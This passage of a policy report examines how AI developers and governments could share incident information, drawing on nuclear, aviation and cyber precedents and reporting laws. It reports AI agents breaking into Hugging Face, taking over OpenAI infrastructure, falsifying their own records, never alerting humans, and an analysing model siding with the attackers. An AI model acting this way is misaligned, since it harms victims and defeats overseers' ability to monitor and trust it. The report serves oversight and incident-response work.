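The argument became much more heated after 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing developers could discuss joint limits on the pace of development (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* calls the proposal narrow, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad one. The phrase "moat-digging" came from the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who suspects that regulation combined with an exemption would protect the leaders from newcomers. Ferguson opposed withdrawing the old guidelines in 2024, so he isn't hostile to helping competitors collaborate.

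Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, described it as a pretext for a cartel, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. The article also describes a European case that gives the suspicion some support. Legitimate cooperation on cleaner exhausts gave carmakers an occasion to agree not to do better than the law required, and they were fined about a billion dollars.

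David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, disagrees, arguing that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output and that existing doctrine protects it. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, thinks legitimate safety cooperation needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Both positions imply that developers can already legally warn one another of dangers.

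Companies still have reason to worry because private parties can sue as well as regulators. Four consumers have accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow AI down, in a complaint based on the companies' public statements (Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Agency guidance may persuade a court but doesn't bind it. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* adds that companies would also face questions about trade secrets, export controls and their duties to shareholders.

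The antitrust dispute is about whether AI developers may agree to slow down together. Hardly anyone in it claims that warning a rival about a flaw or an escaped agent is illegal. Antitrust law therefore seems to cause anxiety and legal fees for developers who share emergency warnings, rather than prohibit the warnings. A short official statement covering AI incidents would remove much of that anxiety and expense without any exemption for agreements to slow development. An emergency could still raise a hard legal question if several developers had to agree to stop using a dangerous technique at the same time.

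### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer wanted to warn other plants, but the warning never reached their operators. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators made much the same mistake, and part of the core melted.

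American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations before the end of 1979. It circulates reports of significant events and sends teams, including staff from other companies, to inspect every plant. It keeps each plant's grade confidential, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with their peers'. A federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the regulator could withhold reports that the institute gave it voluntarily, which protected candour but limited what the public could learn.

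The results look good. The average American reactor shut down automatically about seven times in 1980, but only once or twice a year by 1990. The institute doesn't deserve all the credit, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules during that period.

The companies had unusually strong reasons to care about one another's mistakes. If one plant has an accident, federal law can require the owners of all the others to help pay the damages, now up to roughly $160 million per reactor. This shared liability resembles the charge that Gordon and colleagues proposed for cybersecurity clubs. Another accident could also have turned the public against every plant in the country. The insurer that covers damage to the plants also takes the institute's grades into account.

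The institute's private criticism had more force because a regulator could close a plant. The institute had complained for years about management at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In March 1987 the commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The company's leaders left the following year, after the institute took its criticism to the board.

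The World Association of Nuclear Operators, which the industry founded in 1989 after Chernobyl, extended peer reviews and shared event reports to other countries. No world regulator backs it, and its members don't share liability across borders as American owners do. TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima plant, was a member before the 2011 disaster, but confidential peer review had not been enough to make it prepare for a large tsunami. After the disaster, the association decided to inspect plants more often and more thoroughly.

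### NASA's confidential aviation reports

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction for the approach to Washington's Dulles airport. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and nearly hit the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

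The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots hesitated to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had technical expertise and no power to punish anyone, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes names and identifying details before adding a report to a public database, and alerts people who can fix urgent hazards. A pilot who reports within ten days can avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation, but not for a crime or an accident. NASA has received more than two million reports.

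That number shows that people trust the system, but it doesn't measure how safe flying is, because reporting is voluntary. People report partly to avoid a penalty, so the immunity would do little to encourage reports if the FAA didn't punish pilots who say nothing.

AI developers could copy some of this more easily than the nuclear model. NASA takes reports directly from pilots, mechanics and controllers, without needing an airline's approval. OpenAI's new rules let any employee flag strange behaviour, but the report stays inside the company. An outside body that accepted confidential reports from staff could have learned of the German wiki even after OpenAI's officials decided not to disclose it.

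Anonymity would be harder to preserve than in aviation, where a report about a botched landing could come from any of hundreds of thousands of pilots. Perhaps half a dozen companies could have filed a report about a new model escaping a test, and rivals would soon guess which one did. Anonymous reporting suits the much larger number of businesses that only use AI agents.

### Sector centres for cyber threats

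The financial industry's information sharing and analysis centre opened in 1999 and grew to about 5,000 member firms. Banks have reasons to take part that firms in other industries often lack. They face the same criminals, their systems are connected, and their supervisors ask about security. Members can also submit reports anonymously.

Members of a large sharing scheme don't necessarily contribute to it. The Department of Homeland Security built an automated exchange for technical signs of cyberattacks, with legal protection under the 2015 Act. By mid-2018 only six organisations outside the federal government were sending it data, although many more were receiving data from it. The total volume shared fell by more than 90% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency stopped contributing. Legal protection evidently didn't persuade most companies to contribute, which is some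 evidence that antitrust reform wouldn't do so in AI either.

Free-riding explains part of this, but a busy security team also has little reason to join in if all it gets is a stream of internet addresses without context. The Forum limits itself to a few categories of information that member teams can act on, which may help it avoid that problem.

### Meltdown and Spectre

Rivals cooperated more closely over two flaws in computer processors, Meltdown and Spectre. Researchers at Google reported them to the chip designers Intel, AMD and Arm in June 2017. The flaws could let one program read another's private data and affected most of the world's computers, including phones and cloud servers. No company could protect users alone, because fixing the flaws required changes to chips' internal code, operating systems and browsers. Intel, AMD, Arm, Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and Linux developers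 worked on fixes under an embargo that lasted seven months instead of the 90 days Google normally allowed.

The flaws stayed secret until the last week. Developers had to change Linux in public, and outsiders worked out from the changes that something was wrong, so the companies announced the flaws on 3 January 2018, six days earlier than planned. Most large vendors had fixes ready or nearly ready, and nobody has found evidence of widespread attacks. Some of Intel's updates made computers restart unexpectedly, and later that month Intel told customers to stop installing them.

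Most of the harm fell on the companies that weren't told. Several smaller cloud providers learned of the flaws from the news and had to rush to protect their customers. Intel hadn't told the US government's computer emergency team either, although some Chinese customers had heard in advance. A closed group chosen for its ability to write patches will favour large firms, and the Forum also favours them.

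The embargo needed no immunity or regulator because every participant was exposed to the flaw, each needed the others' work, and Google's researchers could publish if the vendors delayed too long. A jailbreak that works on several developers' models is a similar case, and the Forum should handle it well. A misconfigured test at one company is different, because the company's rivals have nothing to repair unless they have made the same mistake.

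### What the AI industry has and lacks

| Arrangement | Cost to others of one member's failure | Host | Protection for those who share | Outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear institute | High, through shared liability | Industry body | Confidential grades | Regulator can close plants |
| NASA aviation reports | Moderate, through public trust in flying | Neutral agency | Anonymity and waived penalties | FAA can punish pilots |
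| Financial cyber centre | Moderate, through connected systems | Member-run body | Anonymity and legal protection | Bank supervisors |
| Meltdown and Spectre | High, through a shared flaw | None | Embargo | Researchers could publish |
| Frontier Model Forum | Low to moderate | Member-funded body | Confidentiality | Limited and recent |

The Forum already has what a small group needs to share information about technical flaws. It mainly lacks a reason for members to report their own failures. No AI developer has to help pay for damage caused by another's agents, and a developer may even gain customers from a rival's scandal. The Hugging Face break-in hurt confidence in the whole industry, so developers do share some of the harm, but they face nothing like a $160 million bill. Requiring them to join a common liability pool would give them a financial stake in each other's failures more directly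 than another voluntary pledge would.

A neutral host would be easier to provide. The Forum can hardly offer members immunity from lawsuits or regulators, and a developer's employees may not trust a body that their employer funds. A government agency with no enforcement role could take their reports, as NASA does for aviation, while a different agency enforced any duty to report.

### Proposals for an AI centre

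The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre led by the Department of Homeland Security. The centre would share information about AI security threats among operators of critical infrastructure, including many of the organisations that the Forum leaves out. But creating the centre would not by itself require a developer to report that its own agents were the threat.

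*AI Security Priorities* asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other organisations what would do most for AI security. They ranked systems for sharing threats, incidents and lessons second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage, but only sixth in cost-effectiveness. That ranking seems sensible, given the cybersecurity exchanges where little is shared. Several of the paper's authors work for AI security companies and disclose that some of its recommendations could expand their market, but they don't list a sharing centre as an example.

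Two founders of AIUC, a company that certifies and insures AI agents, want a common place where businesses can report agent failures in a standard format, anonymously if necessary (SC Media). They stress that a useful report must record the agent's inputs as well as its actions, because an outside web page that misled the agent may later change or disappear. Their company would benefit from better data on losses, but that interest could be useful, because an insurer that pays for failures at many firms has a reason to spread lessons between them, as the nuclear insurer does.

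The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers first and to explore exchanges with governments. Adding xAI would help against jailbreaks but would still leave out the organisations that agents have broken into.

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international version at an online meeting of leaders on 28 October 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*, he wants willing countries and other parties to begin with a small pilot, agree on categories of incident and what to share, and then work out how to exchange it securely. He cited aviation as his model. Most information about AI safety now comes from developers, he argued, but governments and businesses that use AI also see serious failures and near-misses. His plan would include these users, who have less to lose from reporting than developers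 do, though some of them, like the Philadelphia police, may not know that they have anything to report.

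## Controlled access for outside investigators and defenders

Businesses and governments that use AI can report only what they notice, and the rest of the evidence is usually in the developer's records. Through structured access, a developer can let chosen outsiders examine records it won't publish and let chosen defenders use a powerful model it won't release.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) presents controlled access as a way to deploy AI models safely. The developer decides who may use the model and for what, and stops users from modifying it or building a copy without those limits. In an early example, approved users sent text to OpenAI's GPT-3 over the internet, and OpenAI could watch for misuse and block offenders.

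Shevlane argues that withholding part of the information about a dual-use technology often fails, because people end up knowing either too little to use it at all or enough to use it for anything. Microsoft researchers who worried about offensive output released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, but users could find substitutes online. Developers can also close a user's account, but they can't take back information once it is published.

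He thinks selective disclosure works better for plain facts, such as medical data. An agent's log mixes facts with instructions. A developer can safely publish when an agent reached the internet, but the commands the agent used might help an attacker do the same. Sometimes a model's output is enough. In 2020 DeepMind gave biologists AlphaFold 2's predictions of coronavirus protein structures without giving them the model.

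| Form of access | What the outsider gets | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Queries through an interface | The model's answers | Safeguards, usage limits and the account |
| Inspection on the premises | Records and conversations with staff | Which records, for how long, and what leaves the building |
| Secure or remote computing | The results of an analysis, without the data | The data that goes into the analysis |
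| Release to vetted users | A more capable model, or one with fewer safeguards | Who qualifies |

In the remote version Shevlane describes, a researcher sends the developer an analysis program, and the developer runs it on the model and returns the results. Protected hardware or encryption could prove that the developer ran the right program, but not that it supplied all the relevant data, which was the main difficulty when outsiders investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

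### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July 2026, eight days after publicly disclosing the break-in, OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders investigate. Two of them, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, is chief scientist at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI models under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms. The investigators expected to spend two days on OpenAI's premises but spent six, over three visits, and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers.

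OpenAI set the period to be investigated as 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions about matters such as which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI added one of them, on whether the design of the hacking test contributed to the agents' behaviour.

The agreement excluded the questions most likely to embarrass OpenAI. The investigators could not assess the company's safeguards, its internal investigation or its planned repairs. They also did not cover the agents' misbehaviour in training since May, or the agents' takeover of OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July. The public therefore still relies largely on OpenAI's account of why its staff misjudged the early alerts.

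METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and the investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 worth. This is probably a smaller threat to METR's independence than its need to be invited back. Wijk and colleagues write that METR relies on good working relationships with companies, and that they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in. They stand by their conclusions but admit that these concerns affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction. That admission partly concedes the objection that the company chooses its investigator.

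OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could publish the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact anything else that wasn't already public. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some figures and some details of how it had trained and used the main model. Most of the redactions the report explains were meant to protect intellectual property, so commercial secrecy limited this investigation more visibly than concerns about hazardous information did.

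The investigators state at the top of the report that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they say so. Shevlane compares controlled disclosure to a sniffer dog, which signals that a bag contains explosives without revealing the rest of the contents. The investigators' statement is a useful safeguard because they could have warned readers if OpenAI had insisted on hiding something important, without revealing what it was, although they couldn't have forced OpenAI to publish it.

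### How much of the evidence the investigators saw

On the first visit the investigators had about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI then supplied about 200 more, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To estimate how much they were missing, Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from a board the agents had used to communicate and identified 15 about the attack on Hugging Face. They could trace only three of the 15 to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample, which suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

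OpenAI then invited the investigators back and provided about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time they could trace 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and they estimated they had a little over 90% of the activity on the message board. They learned only on this third visit that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records. The investigators found falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts. These were small tests, but the investigators can't rule out subtler ones.

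A company in a hurry could have stopped after the second visit without acting in bad faith. On 3 August the investigators had asked for broader data but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted that offer at first, because assembling all the data would have taken substantially longer. If the investigation had ended with the second visit, the public would have received an honest report that was based on less than a third of the evidence and didn't mention the successful falsification.

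A hostile company could have limited the investigation much more by choosing narrower dates, redacting most of the findings or refusing to hand over the message board. Without the board, the investigators would have had no random sample to trace and no good way to estimate what was missing. Future agreements should therefore guarantee investigators at least one complete record, even a crude one, so that they can check the company's selections against it.

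OpenAI published its own report on the same day, drawing partly on the outsiders' work. A company can publish any fact about its agents that an investigator can, but it can't credibly vouch for its own choice of evidence. The outsiders' main contribution was to measure how complete the evidence was and list what they couldn't establish. They also checked whether the agents might have raised the alarm, and found only three to six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a human or report the behaviour outside. None of those agents did so, which is discouraging for anyone hoping that agents will report one another.

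Even these findings depended on OpenAI's technology. Most transcripts were too long for a person to read, so the investigators had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them. That model had taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. The investigators caught it making errors and often siding uncritically with the attacking agents, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied. They had no access to the research model behind the other 95%. OpenAI had deactivated that model and said its own researchers couldn't access it either.

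### Checking the findings later

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the investigation, because the transcripts remain with the company. Outsiders can check a few points against other evidence. For example, Hugging Face reports that it cut off the attackers on 13 July, which matches the transcripts. But outsiders can't use such evidence to check the classification of what hundreds of agents were trying to do.

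A second team could repeat more of the analysis by remote computing, if OpenAI kept the data and agreed to run the team's programs. The team would also need to know that nobody had altered the records. One possible solution is to publish cryptographic hashes of them. Anthropic did this for software flaws when it launched its programme for defenders, publishing hashes of the details that it couldn't yet reveal (Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026)). A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. If a developer published a hash of its logs on the first day of an incident, investigators could detect any later changes. The hash would reveal almost nothing to rivals or attackers, but it couldn't show whether the logs were complete or accurate to begin with.

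The investigation also took four weeks from agreement to publication, which is quick for a report on more than a thousand long transcripts but far too slow to help contain a break-in. However, OpenAI received a first draft within four days, so it could act on the findings long before the public saw them. During an emergency, the private draft would matter most, and the affected company would need it as much as the developer would.

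### Project Glasswing and its members

Hugging Face had to analyse the attack with an open-weight model because commercial models refused to help. Anthropic and OpenAI now run programmes that give vetted defenders access to models with fewer restrictions. These programmes provide a capability rather than information about an incident, and they are structured access in Shevlane's original sense.

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The partners received Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release, to find and fix flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and gave $4 million to open-source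 security groups.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any of the new partners' code could be catastrophic, and for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each partner also had to meet security requirements. Anthropic didn't name the new partners, but SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that they included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

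These criteria make sense if a fix at one supplier protects millions of its customers. They also exclude most of the organisations that an attack would hurt. In the same announcement, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing had about 200 members, and Chinese technology firms couldn't join.

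In August, Anthropic began offering more defenders the results of its model's work without direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) describes security products that run the newer Mythos 5 in the background and return only a patch or an alert. A customer can scan its own code but can't ask the model to write an attack. This approach comes closest to giving defenders the model's benefits without its hazards. It suits routine repairs better than an unfamiliar emergency, when a responder may need to ask a question that the product's designers didn't foresee.

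### More flaws than anyone can fix

Most of the more than 10,000 serious flaws that Glasswing's partners found remain private, but Anthropic has published figures for its own scan of open-source software. Its May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Six outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of those. About 91% were real, and 62% were both real and serious.

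By then Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75. It was early in the usual 90-day period for a fix, but some overloaded maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

The backlog has grown since. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities and knew of 97 fixes, according to figures that Openwall (2026) copied from the company's public dashboard. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 fixes (Anthropic, 2026). Between those dates it reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three fixes a day. The share known to be fixed doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known fix tripled to almost 4,500. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so the true number of fixes is probably higher.

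Responding to the May results, Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. Withholding hazardous details of unfixed flaws is reasonable, but the hazard doesn't justify unclear totals, and Anthropic's totals are hard to reconcile. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared the company's records in September and found 421 fixes on its dashboard but only 202 in its detailed ledger. Where the ledger gave both Claude's and the maintainers' ratings, Claude had rated 91.5% of flaws serious, but the maintainers agreed with Claude in only about half of all cases.

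Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, but anyone can check his counts against the ledger. He is less convincing when he doubts Anthropic's claim that 91% of findings are real. He notes that the company had withdrawn more findings than maintainers had fixed. But more than 2,000 reported findings were still waiting for an outcome, and withdrawals may be overrepresented among the early results because rejecting a mistaken report can take much less time than repairing a real flaw.

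The maintainers have the reports and are free to act on them but lack the time, so neither secrecy nor hazard explains most of this backlog. A developer that found a dangerous flaw during an emergency could reach the right volunteer within minutes and still wait weeks for a repair.

OpenAI tried to address this with Patch the Planet, in which engineers from the security company Trail of Bits check each finding and help write the fix. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs in the first week, along with 64 proposed code changes and 51 filed issues across 19 projects. One maintainer called the reports better than any others the project had received that year, though Trail of Bits chose which testimonials to publish. The approach is sensible because a proposed fix saves a volunteer more time than another warning. But it requires dozens of skilled engineers,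 so it is harder to expand than a scanning service.

### Who decides which defenders qualify

OpenAI's wider programme, Daybreak, grew out of its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme. In April 2026 the company said it was opening that scheme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*). Glasswing's members are moving into a similar tiered system, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes. The table shows both companies' rules in the autumn of 2026.

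| Tier | Typical work | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Incident response, analysing malicious software, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users each |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | High-risk tests of systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users each |
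| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Incident response, analysing malicious software, checking patches | Organisations and individuals |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations |

A company in Hugging Face's position could now apply for Defense Access or Daybreak Blue. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, but that wait could take up most of a three-day break-in, so defenders would need to qualify before an emergency. They would also need to check what their access allows, because OpenAI keeps the standard safeguards on its Astra models for Daybreak Blue users.

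Independent researchers can't apply for the higher tiers at either company. Anthropic asks small testing firms without recognised credentials for at least a year of registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. These rules make it harder for an attacker to pose as a security firm, but they also shut out some capable people who work alone. *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that OpenAI pledged $1 billion in subsidised access and support over six months in September. OpenAI still decides whom to admit based on each applicant's identity, purpose, risk and ability to improve security for others.

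Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) complains that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the strongest tools. Shevlane anticipated this complaint and argued that governments could set the rules for access, or that an independent body could host models from many developers and decide who may use them. He also argued that giving everyone a model wouldn't give the public any say over how others use it. Anthropic suggested at Glasswing's launch that an independent body might eventually be the best place for such work. For now, the US government helps Anthropic review applicants for its highest tier, which adds some public oversight but may worry foreign operators of power grids.

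Defenders can lose their access too. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw it at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It needs that power to stop abuse, but an automatic filter could mistake a defender handling real attack code for an abuser. Governments can also cut off access, as the US government did in 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export-control rules. A hospital that depended on either model would have had no say in the decision. Defenders therefore have good reason to keep an open-weight model on their own computers, even if it is weaker.

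### Government testers and resident evaluators

An investigation after a disaster depends on the company being willing to invite investigators. Government testing before release is more routine. In 2024 the American institute now called CAISI signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Its British counterpart, AISI, tested Mythos Preview even though the public couldn't use it. Anthropic cites AISI's finding that the model was the first to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks.

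Such access can lead to quick fixes. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and OpenAI said it repaired them within one working day. The institutes can also keep dangerous details secret, but they depend on what the developer provides, as their restricted tests of Kimi K3 showed.

Testing a model before its release wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. Most of the agents ran on the unreleased research model, which had no release date to trigger that testing. The danger arose inside the company, during an internal test with tens of thousands of agents running at once. To prevent it, someone would have had to watch the company's internal work, or at least the alerts its staff were misreading.

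Embedded evaluators could do that. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give outside evaluators a continuing place inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. Evaluators already inside don't have to negotiate entry during a crisis, and they can compare an incident with what they saw in the months before. Even the prospect of an outside review can help, as it did when Anthropic found its fourth hacking case.

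An evaluator embedded in a company may still not see the right records. Under the terms that METR accepted in July, the company could have barred an evaluator from asking why staff dismissed an alert. It might also replace an evaluator who asked too often. Appointing evaluators for a fixed term would make that harder, as would paying them from a fund that no single developer controls.

The evaluators would also need permission to warn people outside the company. Suppose one had noticed in May that OpenAI's agents were using credentials exposed by Hugging Face's users. If a confidentiality agreement let the evaluator tell only OpenAI, Hugging Face would have been no safer until OpenAI's leaders understood the problem. If the agreement let the evaluator privately warn any affected organisation without the developer's consent, a warning could have reached Hugging Face more than a month before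 the break-in.

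## Reporting duties and government channels

An evaluator inside a company needs the company's permission to warn anyone outside it, but a law can require the company to report. California, New York, the European Union and China all have reporting rules that could apply in an AI emergency, but the California and New York laws cover almost nothing that went wrong in 2026.

### What the laws cover

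The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires frontier developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first two are death or bodily injury resulting from unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or bodily injury resulting from the developer losing control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or destroying more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The fourth, which does not require injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

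Gomez and colleagues read the law as also covering stolen weights that lead to property damage. But that wording appears only in the law's chapter on whistleblowers, and the definition that governs developers' reports is narrower. If a thief stole a leading model's weights and caused enormous financial losses, the developer might still not have to report it to California.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses almost the same four definitions. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley.

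According to GovAI, California officials said the Hugging Face break-in didn't meet the state's reporting threshold. The deception clause is the only one that could plausibly have applied, since some of the agents falsified parts of their records. But for it to apply, the falsifications would have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the developer is the first to judge whether they do.

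The EU's rules cover more kinds of incident. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". These include deaths, serious harm to health or property, violations of fundamental rights, and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply. It gives them two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. Signatories must also send updates while the incident continues and a final report afterwards.

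In China, much of the duty to report AI incidents comes from general cybersecurity rules. Since November 2025, the company running the affected network has had to report a serious cybersecurity incident within hours. If a Chinese developer's AI agent broke into a hospital's network, the hospital would clearly have to report the break-in, but the developer might not.

| Rule | Deadline | Recipient | Whom the recipient may tell |
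|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days from discovery | State Office of Emergency Services | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Other government bodies |
| EU AI Act and code | 2 to 15 days from awareness that the model was involved | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Other authorities, under confidentiality rules |
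| China, cybersecurity incidents | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other companies | Sector regulators and police, or the provincial cyberspace office | Higher authorities and other relevant agencies |

Both American laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The developer must then tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

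California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, and the EU's authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive. The American laws let officials pass reports to other parts of government, but neither expressly authorises them to share reports with the company an agent has broken into, or with a rival developer with the same flaw. New York's law directs its office to consider the need to coordinate with "other entities", which is a weak basis for an urgent warning. Officials might still telephone a victim without forwarding the report, but neither law clearly requires them to.

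The public will get only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Because there are so few frontier developers, these summaries will either be too vague to learn much from or make it easy to guess which developer was responsible.

The reports can be very short. Both states ask for the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether it involved internal use of the model. They don't ask for logs, the technique or a remedy, so the first report should rarely contain a valuable trade secret. The drawback is that a developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

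New York also requires each large frontier developer to name three contacts who will answer questions from government. A similar list that victims could use would have helped Hugging Face in July.

The penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, although smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents. They are small for companies of that size, at up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York.

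California also protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when they warn the state attorney general or a federal authority about a danger. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law or that a catastrophic risk creates a specific and substantial danger to the public. An employee who knew about the German wiki would have had trouble meeting either condition.

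### Applying the deadlines to the Medicare breach

In the Medicare case, the breach happened on 18 June 2026 and OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September. The exact date in August when OpenAI found the breach isn't public, so the table gives a range. It also assumes that OpenAI had confirmed the breach by the time it wrote to Australia. The dates are the last days on which OpenAI could have met each deadline, if the rule applied.

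| Deadline | If the clock starts at the event | If it starts at detection | If it starts at confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 15 days | 3 July | 16 August to 15 September | 25 September at the latest |
| EU code, 5 days for a cyber breach | 23 June | 6 August to 5 September | 15 September at the latest |
| New York, 72 hours | 21 June | 4 August to 3 September | 13 September at the latest |
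| China, 4 hours | 18 June | 1 to 31 August | 10 September at the latest |

If reporting deadlines ran from the event itself, OpenAI would have been at least 69 days late under every rule. It could not have complied, because it didn't know about the breach. Such deadlines would give developers a reason to watch their agents more closely, but would also discourage them from searching old transcripts, because they would already have missed the deadline for any incident they found.

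If the reporting deadlines ran from detection, a report on 10 September would have missed the deadlines in New York, the EU and China, whichever day in August OpenAI found the breach. It would have met California's deadline if OpenAI found the breach on or after 26 August.

If the deadlines ran from confirmation, OpenAI could have met even the four-hour one by becoming confident on 10 September. The company decides how much to investigate before it is confident, so a short deadline that runs from confirmation can be easier to meet than a longer one that runs from detection.

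California counts its reporting period from "discovering" the incident, which could mean finding a suspicious transcript or establishing what happened. New York defines the start of its 72 hours more carefully, as when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to support a reasonable belief that one has. The law joins these with "or" and doesn't specify which governs. The sensible reading is that the period starts at whichever comes first, since otherwise a developer could avoid the reasonable-belief test by postponing its determination.

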